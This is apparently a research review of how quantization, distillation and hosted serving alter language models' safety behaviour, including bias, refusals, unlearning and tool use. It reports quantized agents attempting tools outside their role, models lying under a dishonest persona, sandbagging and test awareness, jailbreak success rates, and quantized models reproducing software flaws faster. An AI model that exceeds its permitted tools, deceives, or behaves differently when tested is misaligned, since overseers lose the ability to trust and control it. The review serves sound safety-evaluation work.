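Quantization can change how a model treats particular groups without changing its overall bias score. Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized versions of ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on 13 sets of questions about bias. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall score. In the quantized versions of Qwen2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by about 10 points, while those about men rose by 7 points. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones.

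Plain 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias measures, while the 4-bit methods changed 9% to 13%. The changes increased bias about as often as they reduced it, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed on whether quantization makes models more biased.

Answers can change because of random sampling or grading errors rather than damage to the model. Ferrara's 8-bit to 4-bit Qwen builds changed whether any of five answers endorsed the stereotype on 9% to 13% of the multilingual prompts, about the rate expected from running the same model twice. Hua and colleagues avoided this random variation by testing at temperature 0. But they used a judge model for the open-ended answers, and on some datasets about half of the changes it flagged were mistakes, so the flip rates for those datasets are upper limits.

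*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. It measured fairness in English, French, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, and safety in English, Korean and Arabic. It reports that quantization reduced safety most in languages other than English. A developer who tests a quantized model only in English could miss this.

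Their fairness results are mixed, although they conclude that quantization consistently makes models less fair. All five quantization methods improved Qwen2.5 7B's score on StereoSet, which scores models on choosing sensible sentences without favouring stereotypes. On a test of whether models judge toxic comments equally well for different groups, Llama 3.1 8B's score barely changed, while Gemma 7B's fell from 0.487 to 0.412 with AWQ and rose to 0.551 with another method, SmoothQuant.

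### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

To limit the damage, Al Hakim and colleagues leave some weights unrounded. They first estimate how sensitive the model's errors on a set of examples are to each weight, using the average squared gradient. (A gradient measures how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly.) They do this for examples about fairness, examples about safety, and ordinary text, then combine the results:

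score = (F − βG₁) + (S − βG₂)

F and S are the weight's sensitivities for fairness and safety. G₁ and G₂ are its sensitivities for two kinds of ordinary text, and β sets how much G₁ and G₂ count. The weights with the highest scores stay at 16 bits, and the software rounds the rest to 4 bits.

Suppose β is 1. A weight with F = 4, S = 5, G₁ = 2 and G₂ = 3 scores 4. Another weight with the same F and S but with G₁ = 6 and G₂ = 7 scores −4, so the software is more likely to round it, although it matters just as much for fairness and safety. The method protects weights that matter more for fairness and safety than for general ability, and might miss weights that are important for all three.

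Al Hakim and colleagues report that the method reduces the loss of fairness and safety without retraining, which the Q-resafe repair proposed by Chen and colleagues requires. But the examples that determine the fairness and safety scores are in English, so the method may not help equally in Korean or Arabic if different weights matter in those languages.

### Agents that reach for the wrong tools

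An agent makes many decisions in a row and can often recover from a bad one, so its final score may hide a lot of mistakes. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), Jang, Yang and colleagues had quantized models act as customer service agents in simulated conversations. They tested ten combinations of model and task at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and found no reliable change in the final score for any combination.

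The records of individual steps looked different. The table shows results for Gemma-4-31B on 456 conversations about phone problems.

| Measure | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (%) | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| Tool calls naming a tool the agent doesn't have (%) | 19.5 | 38.3 |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Conversations stopped for too many errors | 5 | 46 |

The test allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation, which gave the 4-bit agent chances to recover. When Jang and colleagues rescored the results as if the limit had been two, the gap in completed tasks grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. This is a projection from existing conversations, and agents might behave differently under a real limit.

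Nearly all of the wrong calls were attempts to use the customer's tools, such as the one that switches the customer's phone to airplane mode. The software rejected them. In a product with looser controls, an agent that more often attempts actions outside its role could do harm. The original model made almost all of the same mistakes, but less often. Only 3 of the 4-bit agent's 1,646 wrong calls named a tool that the original had never tried.

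The only other combination with a significant increase was Qwen3.5-27B on phone problems, where wrong calls rose from 0.26% to 1.21%. The newer Qwen3.6 models hardly ever made this mistake at any precision. Developers can therefore count these errors in the original model as an early warning, although a high rate does not always increase with quantization. A smaller Gemma model's rate rose only from 19.3% to 23.1%, which was not significant. When the researchers reminded the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B agent of its tools after each failed call, its wrong calls fell to 2.9%.

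Other experiments also suggest that 4-bit quantization causes problems for agents with some models and tasks. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes 4-bit agents that wrote malformed tool calls and reran tests they had already passed. On the tasks where this mattered, they used a median of 66% more energy than 8-bit agents. In *AgentProv* (2026), both 8-bit models tested chose tools much as the originals did, but only one of the two 4-bit models did. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) examined three models using tools in Polish and advises against running them below 3 bits for agent work. The models made different kinds of mistakes, so knowing how one fails would be little help with another.

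### A faster copy can be better at hacking

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure something different, since a loss of ability would make a model safer. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave models the source code of real programs and descriptions of known flaws, and asked for a file that would crash each program. Every version tried ten tasks three times. The table shows how many of the 30 attempts succeeded.

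| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21 | 21 | not tested |

Quantization didn't noticeably reduce this ability, though 30 attempts are too few to detect a small difference. The two versions of Qwen3.8 had equal totals, but on the four hardest tasks the 8-bit version succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts and the 16-bit version in 4. The 8-bit version had four fewer successes on the other tasks. Each attempt had a two-hour limit, and the 8-bit version wrote 41.5 tokens per second, compared with 23.3 for the 16-bit version. Two of the 8-bit version's successes took more tokens than the 16-bit version could have written in two hours.

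On the easier tasks, the 8-bit version succeeded four fewer times. In two attempts, it ran a program without setting a time limit, and the program hung until the session ended. The 16-bit version usually set a time limit.

Because a quantized copy runs faster than the original, an attacker with a fixed amount of time or money might get more from it, even if rounding adds nothing to what the model knows. A developer who tests only the original under a time limit could underestimate the risk. Comparable tests of biology or chemistry skills at different precisions are hard to find.

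### Rounding can restore removed knowledge

Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget private data, dangerous information or other material, a process called unlearning. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues found that quantizing such a model can bring back part of what it had supposedly forgotten, a result that *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes as a simple but remarkable failure. A refusal test would not reveal that the information had returned.

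The likely reason is that unlearning often changes each weight only slightly. Suppose it lowers a weight from 0.12 to 0.09. With a rounding step of 0.1, both values become 0.1, so the quantized copy has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) argues that if most weights move by less than half a step, the models before and after unlearning will behave similarly once rounded. Steps at 8 bits are about sixteen times finer than at 4, so more of the small changes survive. This is consistent with *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026), which found that forgotten content partly returned at 4 bits but not at 8.

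Newer methods try to make the removal survive quantization. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that its method kept a 4-bit model close to the full-precision one while altering only about 0.1% of the weights. The method in *KUDA* (2026) kept hazardous knowledge from consistently returning at 8 or 4 bits. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal state as it runs, so rounding has no small weight changes to erase. But Khan and Sohel found that none of the methods they compared combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to quantization. A developer who relies on unlearning for safety needs to repeat the removal tests on the quantized build.

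### Truthfulness, deception and awareness of tests

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models whether simple statements were true. Rounding to 4 bits usually lowered accuracy by a few points at most. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, judged 97.2% of plain statements correctly at 16 bits, 95.1% with AWQ and 96.8% with GPTQ. But AWQ lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on pairs of statements joined by "and" from 91.8% to 73.7%, while GPTQ did not lower it. On statements containing "not", the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.2%, and two 2-bit builds of it scored 92.0% and 49.4%.

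Fu and colleagues also told models that they were dishonest assistants who always lied. Many of the models then gave false answers, although their internal states still distinguished true statements from false ones. This happened in 16-bit models as well as 4-bit and 2-bit ones, so it is not evidence that quantization makes a model more deceptive. The researchers did not test strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal.

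Nobody seems to have published a comparison of strategic deception or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) at different precisions. There is some reason to expect an effect, because Tice and colleagues found in 2024 that adding random noise to a model's weights could reveal abilities it had been hiding, and rounding also disturbs the weights. But Kaya's experiments on refusal showed that random noise is a poor predictor of what rounding does.

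Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), researchers found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal states of six models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. No published study appears to examine whether this awareness survives quantization. The closest work, *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), found that models could not recognise their own quantization, but this is weak evidence about whether they can recognise a test.

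### Why short tests stay flat

Standard refusal tests consist largely of clear cases, where rounding seldom changes the model's response. The 16-bit Qwen model in Ferrara's study refused 99.3% of requests on the main harmful list and avoided bias in 95.9% of multiple-choice answers. Hua and colleagues included similarly clear questions about social stigma, which models answered "can't tell" with near certainty, and fewer than 1% of those answers changed.

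Errors also have more chances to occur in long answers. If rounding had a 0.1% chance of changing the direction of the text at each token, it would change a one-token answer 0.1% of the time and a 500-token answer 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). This calculation exaggerates the danger, since most changed words don't affect the meaning. Length alone is not enough to cause a problem, because Ferrara's models wrote equally long articles at 4 bits without losing their rebuttals.

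Some behaviours don't come up in a short test. Bonsai still refuses to explain crimes but has mostly stopped declining to continue prejudiced articles. Multiple-choice questions can't show that Gemma has stopped writing corrections, because they give it no chance to write one.

### What a wider set of tests should contain

A developer could cover most of these gaps by running the following tests on both the original and the variant.

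| Property | Test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Articles and advice, in each language the product supports | Rebuttals, endorsements and repeated prompts, with separate results for each social group |
| Truthfulness | Open questions as well as true-or-false ones | False answers, and answers that avoid the question |
| Agents | Long tasks with tools | Failed and forbidden actions, and success under a strict error limit |
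| Dangerous capabilities | The same tasks with equal time and equal numbers of attempts | Success within each limit |
| Removed knowledge | The developer's own removal tests | Any return of the removed material |
| Deception | Situations that reward misleading the user or hiding an ability | Lies and deliberate failures, with and without signs of a test |

Tests should use the same settings that users get. Reasoning before answering reduced Qwen's endorsements on the multilingual requests by 9.5 to 15.1 points, but reduced Gemma's by at most 1.8. A bias result measured with reasoning on may therefore be wrong for users who turn it off.

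Long answers are also harder to judge. Claude at first labelled 134 of the repeated openings as endorsements, as if the model had written the stereotype itself, until Ferrara added a rule against doing so. Gemini's labels changed from one day to the next, probably because its software had updated automatically. It removed the endorsement label from 24 of the 75 answers it had given it to. If a developer had judged the original before that update and the quantized build after it, the build would have looked less biased than it was.

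## Do distilled models keep their teachers' safety behaviour?

Distilled models often fail to keep their teachers' safety behaviour, and some become less cautious than they were before distillation. Which requests a distilled model refuses depends largely on the model it started from and the examples in its training data.

### Two ways to train a student

The simpler way to distil a model is to train the student on the teacher's written answers. For each token in an answer, the training software adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability the student gives that token. The penalty for each token, called the cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. It is 0.51 if the student gave the token 60% and 0.11 if the student gave it 90%.

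The other way uses the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The teacher gives 90% to "Canberra" and 10% to "The", which would begin a longer sentence, while the student gives them 60% and 40%. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so a student trained to minimise it also learns the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives.

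Developers can combine the two penalties. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × KL divergence

with α set to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.37 in the example. Their cross-entropy term used reference answers from a public dataset, so the teacher contributed only its probabilities.

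Both penalties are averages over the training prompts. If those prompts are all maths problems, the teacher's response to a request for a phishing email doesn't affect either penalty, so a student that writes the email can have exactly the same loss as one that refuses. The teacher's full probabilities don't help much either, because on a maths problem the teacher gives almost no probability to an opening such as "I can't help with that", and the student can't learn from this which requests the teacher would refuse.

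The student's refusals can still change, because the model uses the same weights for maths problems and phishing requests. Training adjusts those weights to improve the maths, and if this weakens refusals, the training data has no examples that would correct it.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 and its students

DeepSeek's R1 family is the best-studied case. R1 has 671 billion weights, and the six original models distilled from it have between 1.5 and 70 billion. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained them.

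R1's training ended with a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and software rewards the better ones. Some of the rewards came from a separate safety model, which DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. This model scored R1's written reasoning as well as its final answers. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400.

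Just before this stage, DeepSeek had trained R1 on 804,745 written examples. It trained the students only on those same examples. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, note that DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the students and documents no safety training for them. About 600,000 of the examples contain reasoning written by an earlier version of R1, so the students learned mostly from a model that did not yet have R1's final safety training.

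Three-quarters of the examples are about maths (395,285) or programming (211,129). Another 20,519 cover science and logic, and 177,812 are general, including creative writing and role-play. DeepSeek lists no safety category. The general examples partly reuse training data from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, and may include some refusals.

Only the largest student started from a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The other five started from Llama and Qwen models not yet trained to act as assistants, so they probably had few refusals to lose. The paper lists five benchmarks for the students, all in maths, science or programming. It rates the safety of R1 itself as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

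### Students compared with their starting models

The 70B student is the easiest to compare with its starting model, since both are chat models. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave both models four sets of harmful tasks and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The table shows the percentage of safe responses from these two models and R1.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (starting model) | 70B student | R1 (teacher) |
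|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student did worse than its starting model on every test, and much worse on misuse of the code tool. The phishing result adds little evidence, because the starting model behaved safely in only 8 of 200 conversations.

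On 250 harmless questions, many of which looked suspicious, the student answered 94.8% in full, compared with 96.8% for the starting model. The difference is only five questions, but it rules out the idea that the student became more helpful by refusing less.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, found a much larger gap under attack. They tested 32 open models and concluded that simple distillation for reasoning causes a "systematic degradation" of safety. In their most striking result, they added text imitating the first thoughts of a cooperative reasoning model to harmful requests from AdvBench. The attack succeeded on 7.9% of requests with the 70B Llama model and 58.6% with the student.

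Part of this increase may come from the scoring. Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is harmful. The Llama model doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, so only the student can be marked unsafe for its reasoning alone. They also name the starting model as Llama 3.1 70B, whereas DeepSeek used Llama 3.3. If that isn't an error in the text, the comparison also includes differences between the two Llama releases.

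Some of their other results don't fit the word "systematic". DeepSeek released another student, based on Qwen3-8B, in May 2025. When Li and colleagues used a similar attack on a different benchmark, this student produced harmful text for 9.0% of requests and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for 16.1%. When the attack supplied the start of the model's reply, the rates were almost equal, at 37.3% and 36.5%. The 32B student in the original series also resisted attacks in the prompt better than its starting model.

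In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested all six original students in March 2025. They used Chinese questions and compared each student with a chat model of the same size and family. The table shows how often each model refused risky questions and how often it gave a harmful reply, in percent. A reply can also be neither, such as a harmless answer.

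| Student | Refusals, chat model | Refusals, student | Harmful replies, chat model | Harmful replies, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 60.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 60.7 | 59.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 52.5 | 55.1 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

On average, the students refused 1.3 points less often, but they also gave harmful replies 2.5 points less often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally weakened safety. Their multiple-choice test, in which models had to identify risky content, supports this more strongly. All six students became 2 to 25 points less accurate on questions about discrimination.

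Zhang and colleagues describe the chat models as the students' starting points, but DeepSeek's own list shows that only the Llama 70B student started from its chat model. For the other five, the table shows whether a user would be safer with the student or with an ordinary chat model of the same size, but it can't show how much safety distillation removed, because those students started from different models.

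The 70B student was less safe than its starting model in English but safer in Chinese, where it refused more often and gave half as many harmful replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese before, and that the Chinese examples in DeepSeek's training data helped it understand the questions.

### Students compared with R1

R1's safety results are a poor guide to those of the 70B student. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the student responded safely to cyberattack requests three times as often as R1, but it responded safely less often than R1 on the broad set of policy violations and the code-tool tasks.

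Distillation gave the student some of R1's skill at persuasion but made it no more likely to refuse phishing requests. A judge model rated the effectiveness of each model's phishing attempts from 0 to 5. The starting model averaged 1.61, the student 1.96 and R1 2.89.

Students may also keep some of their teacher's habits when reasoning about harmful requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied requests that the 8B Llama student sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and found that the first sentence of its reasoning often determined whether it refused. For a request about identity theft, they supplied different first sentences and let the model continue 15 times from each. The model refused every time when the sentence described someone asking it for help, but almost always complied when the sentence described the model itself trying to work out how such a theft might happen.

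The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the 7B Qwen student, which DeepSeek trained on the same data. But after another opening sentence, the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.18 for the Llama student and 0.58 for the Qwen student. Both students may have learned similar associations from the shared data, or from ordinary text before distillation.

### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

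The R1 comparisons mix the effects of several choices, including the training data, the starting models and the switch to written reasoning. Budathoki and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with three pairs of ordinary chat models, each with a teacher of 7 to 9 billion weights and a student of 2 to 3 billion from the same company. They distilled each teacher into its student using about 15,000 harmless instructions, then measured how often the students complied with harmful ones.

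They also varied the chat template, the special markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its reply begins. They kept the markers in one version of the training data and removed them in the other. All the students in the main test then received harmful requests with the markers in place, as in normal use. The table shows the attack success rates in percent on two benchmarks.

| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers |
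|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Harmless data tripled the attack success rate in two cases, and the markers made the damage worse every time. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate the markers with the decision to refuse, and that this association weakens when thousands of examples pair the markers with helpful replies.

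Much of this damage has little to do with the teacher. When the researchers trained the students on the same data with markers but without a teacher's probabilities, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, both slightly higher than with distillation. But HarmBench rates were clearly worse with a teacher for Llama (39.8%, compared with 22.5% without) and Gemma (19.6%, compared with 13.3%). For Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, the main problem seems to be the extra training, as it was for the quantized models that Chen and colleagues retrained on ordinary conversations.

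The researchers also tried giving the markers to only one of the two models during distillation. They conclude that the student's format matters most, but their results suggest that having the markers in both models matters more. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 16.9% when only the teacher had the markers, 18.3% when only the student did, and 51.4% when both did. Llama's HarmBench rate followed the same pattern (11.4%, 13.4% and 39.8%), but it was also high, at 29.8%, when neither model had them, which nobody has explained.

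Distillation with markers changed the models internally much more than quantization does. The refusal direction's similarity to the original fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, but stayed above 0.97 in Kadadekar's quantized builds. Distillation without markers left the similarity at 0.97 or higher. This measure isn't a reliable safety check, since the Llama student distilled without markers scored 0.97 yet complied with more than twice as many HarmBench requests as it did before distillation.

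Removing the markers left the students less useful on ordinary instructions. Llama's score rose from 19.8 to 24.8, compared with 29.0 when the markers were kept. Removing them also gave less protection when users sent requests without markers, as some software does. In that format, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 19.9% before distillation, 41.0% after distillation without markers and 71.5% after distillation with them.

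### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, the researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train the student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats unusually often.

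If teachers passed on their caution in the same way, a student might learn to refuse harmful requests after training only on maths problems. But Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different starting models. An invented model with only two weights illustrates their explanation. Both weights equal 1, and the model's output on number prompts is their sum, 2. If training the teacher to favour cats changes its weights to 1.2 and 1.1, its output on number prompts becomes 2.3. A student that starts with the original weights and learns to output 2.3 moves to 1.15 and 1.15, much closer to the teacher's weights, although it has seen nothing about cats. A student that starts at 2 and 0.3 already outputs 2.3, so its weights don't change.

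DeepSeek trained R1 from its own base model and R1's students from Llama and Qwen models. Because the students don't share R1's starting weights, they probably didn't acquire any of its caution through subliminal learning.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile even when the starting weights match. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B but not in Llama 3.1. LoRA is a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each table of weights:

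W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is the original table, and B and A are two thin tables that the software trains. α sets the strength of the correction and is unrelated to the α in the distillation loss. The rank, r, limits how complex the correction can be. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Subliminal learning was strongest at medium LoRA ranks. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA made the effect disappear.

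The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when it had the same default prompt in training and testing, but 12.9% of the time when the test prompt was empty. According to Nief and colleagues, a separate study by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to the few digits where the teacher's prediction differs from the student's, and removed it by leaving those digits out of training.

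The title of the paper by Nief and colleagues overstates their evidence. Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and outsiders can't check whether LoRA is responsible there too, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customers' versions of those models. A developer who distils a model into a copy of itself still has some reason to be careful, since removing harmful text from the training data might not remove every unwanted trait.

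### Adding refusals to the training data

Students can learn to refuse if their training data includes refusals. After testing the R1 students, Zhang and colleagues trained them and R1 further on about 50,000 examples, a mix of replies to risky requests and ordinary reasoning problems. All seven models then identified risky content more accurately, by 5 to 20 points, refused more risky questions and gave fewer harmful replies. In most cases they did better than the chat models in the earlier comparison.

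The size of the improvement in refusals is uncertain. The paper's introduction gives an average gain of 18.4 points, but its results section gives 13.4 points as the largest gain for any model, so at least one figure must be wrong. The training examples and the test also cover some of the same subjects, such as discrimination, so the gains could be smaller on other kinds of request. The training reduced reasoning scores only slightly, by at most 3.1 points on a maths benchmark and 4.1 on a programming benchmark.

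A teacher can also write the safety examples. In a method called deliberative alignment, the teacher is a reasoning model that receives a harmful request and a written safety policy, and reasons about how the policy applies before it replies. The developer removes the policy from the prompts, discards poor replies and trains the student on the remaining examples, so that the student learns to reason about safety without being shown the policy.

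Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with six students and seven teachers, most of which were themselves distilled from R1. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer than those of smaller teachers. An earlier, smaller study by Shi and colleagues (2025) had linked the safety gap between teacher and student to their difference in size, but this experiment did not support that. Teacher size did affect the students' general ability. The most capable student, Qwen 2.5 14B, lost about half of its score on maths and general knowledge when its teacher had only 1.5 billion weights.

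The students also kept some unsafe behaviour from their starting models. Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student's token probabilities with those of its starting model, using the KL divergence that distillation uses. The divergence tended to be lower for unsafe replies, which suggests that these replies came from what the student had learned before distillation. Many failures were also inconsistent. When the researchers generated eight replies to each harmful request, a student that had failed once often replied safely in more than half of its attempts.

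They used this to build a filter that generates eight replies and picks the one for which the student's internal state least resembles the starting model's. On average, the filter reduced attack success rates by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. It also lowered maths scores by 7.6% and general knowledge scores by 11.4%. Generating eight replies instead of one uses up much of the compute saved by using a small model.

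A student can also learn to refuse harmful requests through ordinary distillation, without reinforcement learning of its own. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, Alibaba made Qwen3-8B by distilling a much larger model that had completed its full training, and used no reinforcement learning on the student. Qwen3-8B still tended to refuse more than the two R1 students in the same study, though the models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

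Large developers often report separate safety scores for the small models they serve, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. With a direct test, nobody has to guess which safety behaviour the student kept from its teacher. Direct testing also catches changes that a comparison with the starting model would miss if that model was never a finished assistant, as with five of the R1 students.

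## Do hosted services behave like the model that was evaluated?

Some hosted services do, and some don't. When a model's weights are public, outsiders can often check by sending the same prompts to a host and to their own copy of the model, then comparing the replies. In a summer 2024 test of this kind, 11 of 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models behaved differently from the weights Meta had released. But hosts change more than precision, so a difference doesn't prove that a host has quantized the model. Very few of these comparisons have measured safety.

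### Comparing many replies at once

A tester can't learn much by comparing one reply from a host with one from their own copy of the model. At temperatures above 0, the two replies will usually differ even if the host is running exactly the same model. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to various hosts of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B at temperature 0 and ran the same prompts on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because the hosts used different software and GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable.

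Testers therefore collect many replies from each source and ask whether both sets could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two replies from the reference weights, and y and y′ are two replies from the service. The kernel k measures how similar two replies are, and E means the average over many pairs. The formula adds the average similarity within each set of replies and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, replies from different sets are on average as similar as replies from the same set, so the result is zero.

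Suppose a prompt allows only two one-token answers, A and B. The reference model answers A 90% of the time and the service does so 70% of the time. The simplest kernel gives 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ.

- Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
- Two service answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- A reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

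MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

With a limited number of replies, the measure can exceed zero by chance alone. To see how far, the tester draws both sets of replies from the reference weights, computes the measure, and repeats this many times. If the real comparison gives a higher value than 95% of these repeats, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference. This test wrongly flags a service that matches the reference about 5% of the time.

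The same-or-different kernel is nearly useless for longer text, because two 50-token replies are hardly ever identical even when they come from the same model. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions where two replies have the same token, so "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" would score 3 out of 4.

The researchers checked how often this test works by applying it to versions of five Llama and Mistral models that they had altered themselves. They compared 32-bit weights with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and with a version that hid a statistical watermark in its text. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but this matters little in practice because developers usually release and test models at 16 bits.

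### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints in 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested endpoints from nine companies that sold access to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, where an endpoint is one company's version of one model. They accepted an endpoint as faithful if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights, and set the false alarm rate for each test at 1%.

| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
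|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure AI Studio | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Eleven failures are too many to all be false alarms, but some may have causes other than quantization. Three sample replies from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B all completed a book reference with the same publisher and year, while three from the reference weights all differed from one another. Gao and colleagues took this as a sign that Perplexity's version gave less varied replies. A lower temperature could have that effect even with unchanged weights, although the researchers had asked every host for a temperature of 1. Whatever the cause, the difference was large. By the same measure, Perplexity's version was about as far from the Llama weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

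Passing the test doesn't prove that an endpoint runs the model at full precision. Together AI was the only host that disclosed quantization at the time, yet all four of its endpoints passed. The company may have quantized other models, or the test may have missed the effect. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication.

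These results are more than two years old and cover models that few large services still promote. But the method still works on any model with public weights, and testing the most expensive endpoint cost less than a dollar for each set of prompts.

Whether an endpoint passes also depends on the prompts. Some endpoints passed when the prompts were Wikipedia articles to continue, but failed on programming tasks or general instructions. For example, Fireworks AI's Llama 3.1 8B passed the Wikipedia test but failed the other two.

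### Detecting a host that hides the change

A host that wanted to save money without getting caught could send only some requests to a cheaper copy. It could also detect tests, for instance by noticing the same prompt ten times in a row, and answer them with the full model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that is harder for the service to spot because it sends each prompt only once and uses ordinary user messages as prompts. The tester also generates 100 replies to each prompt from a local copy of the weights.

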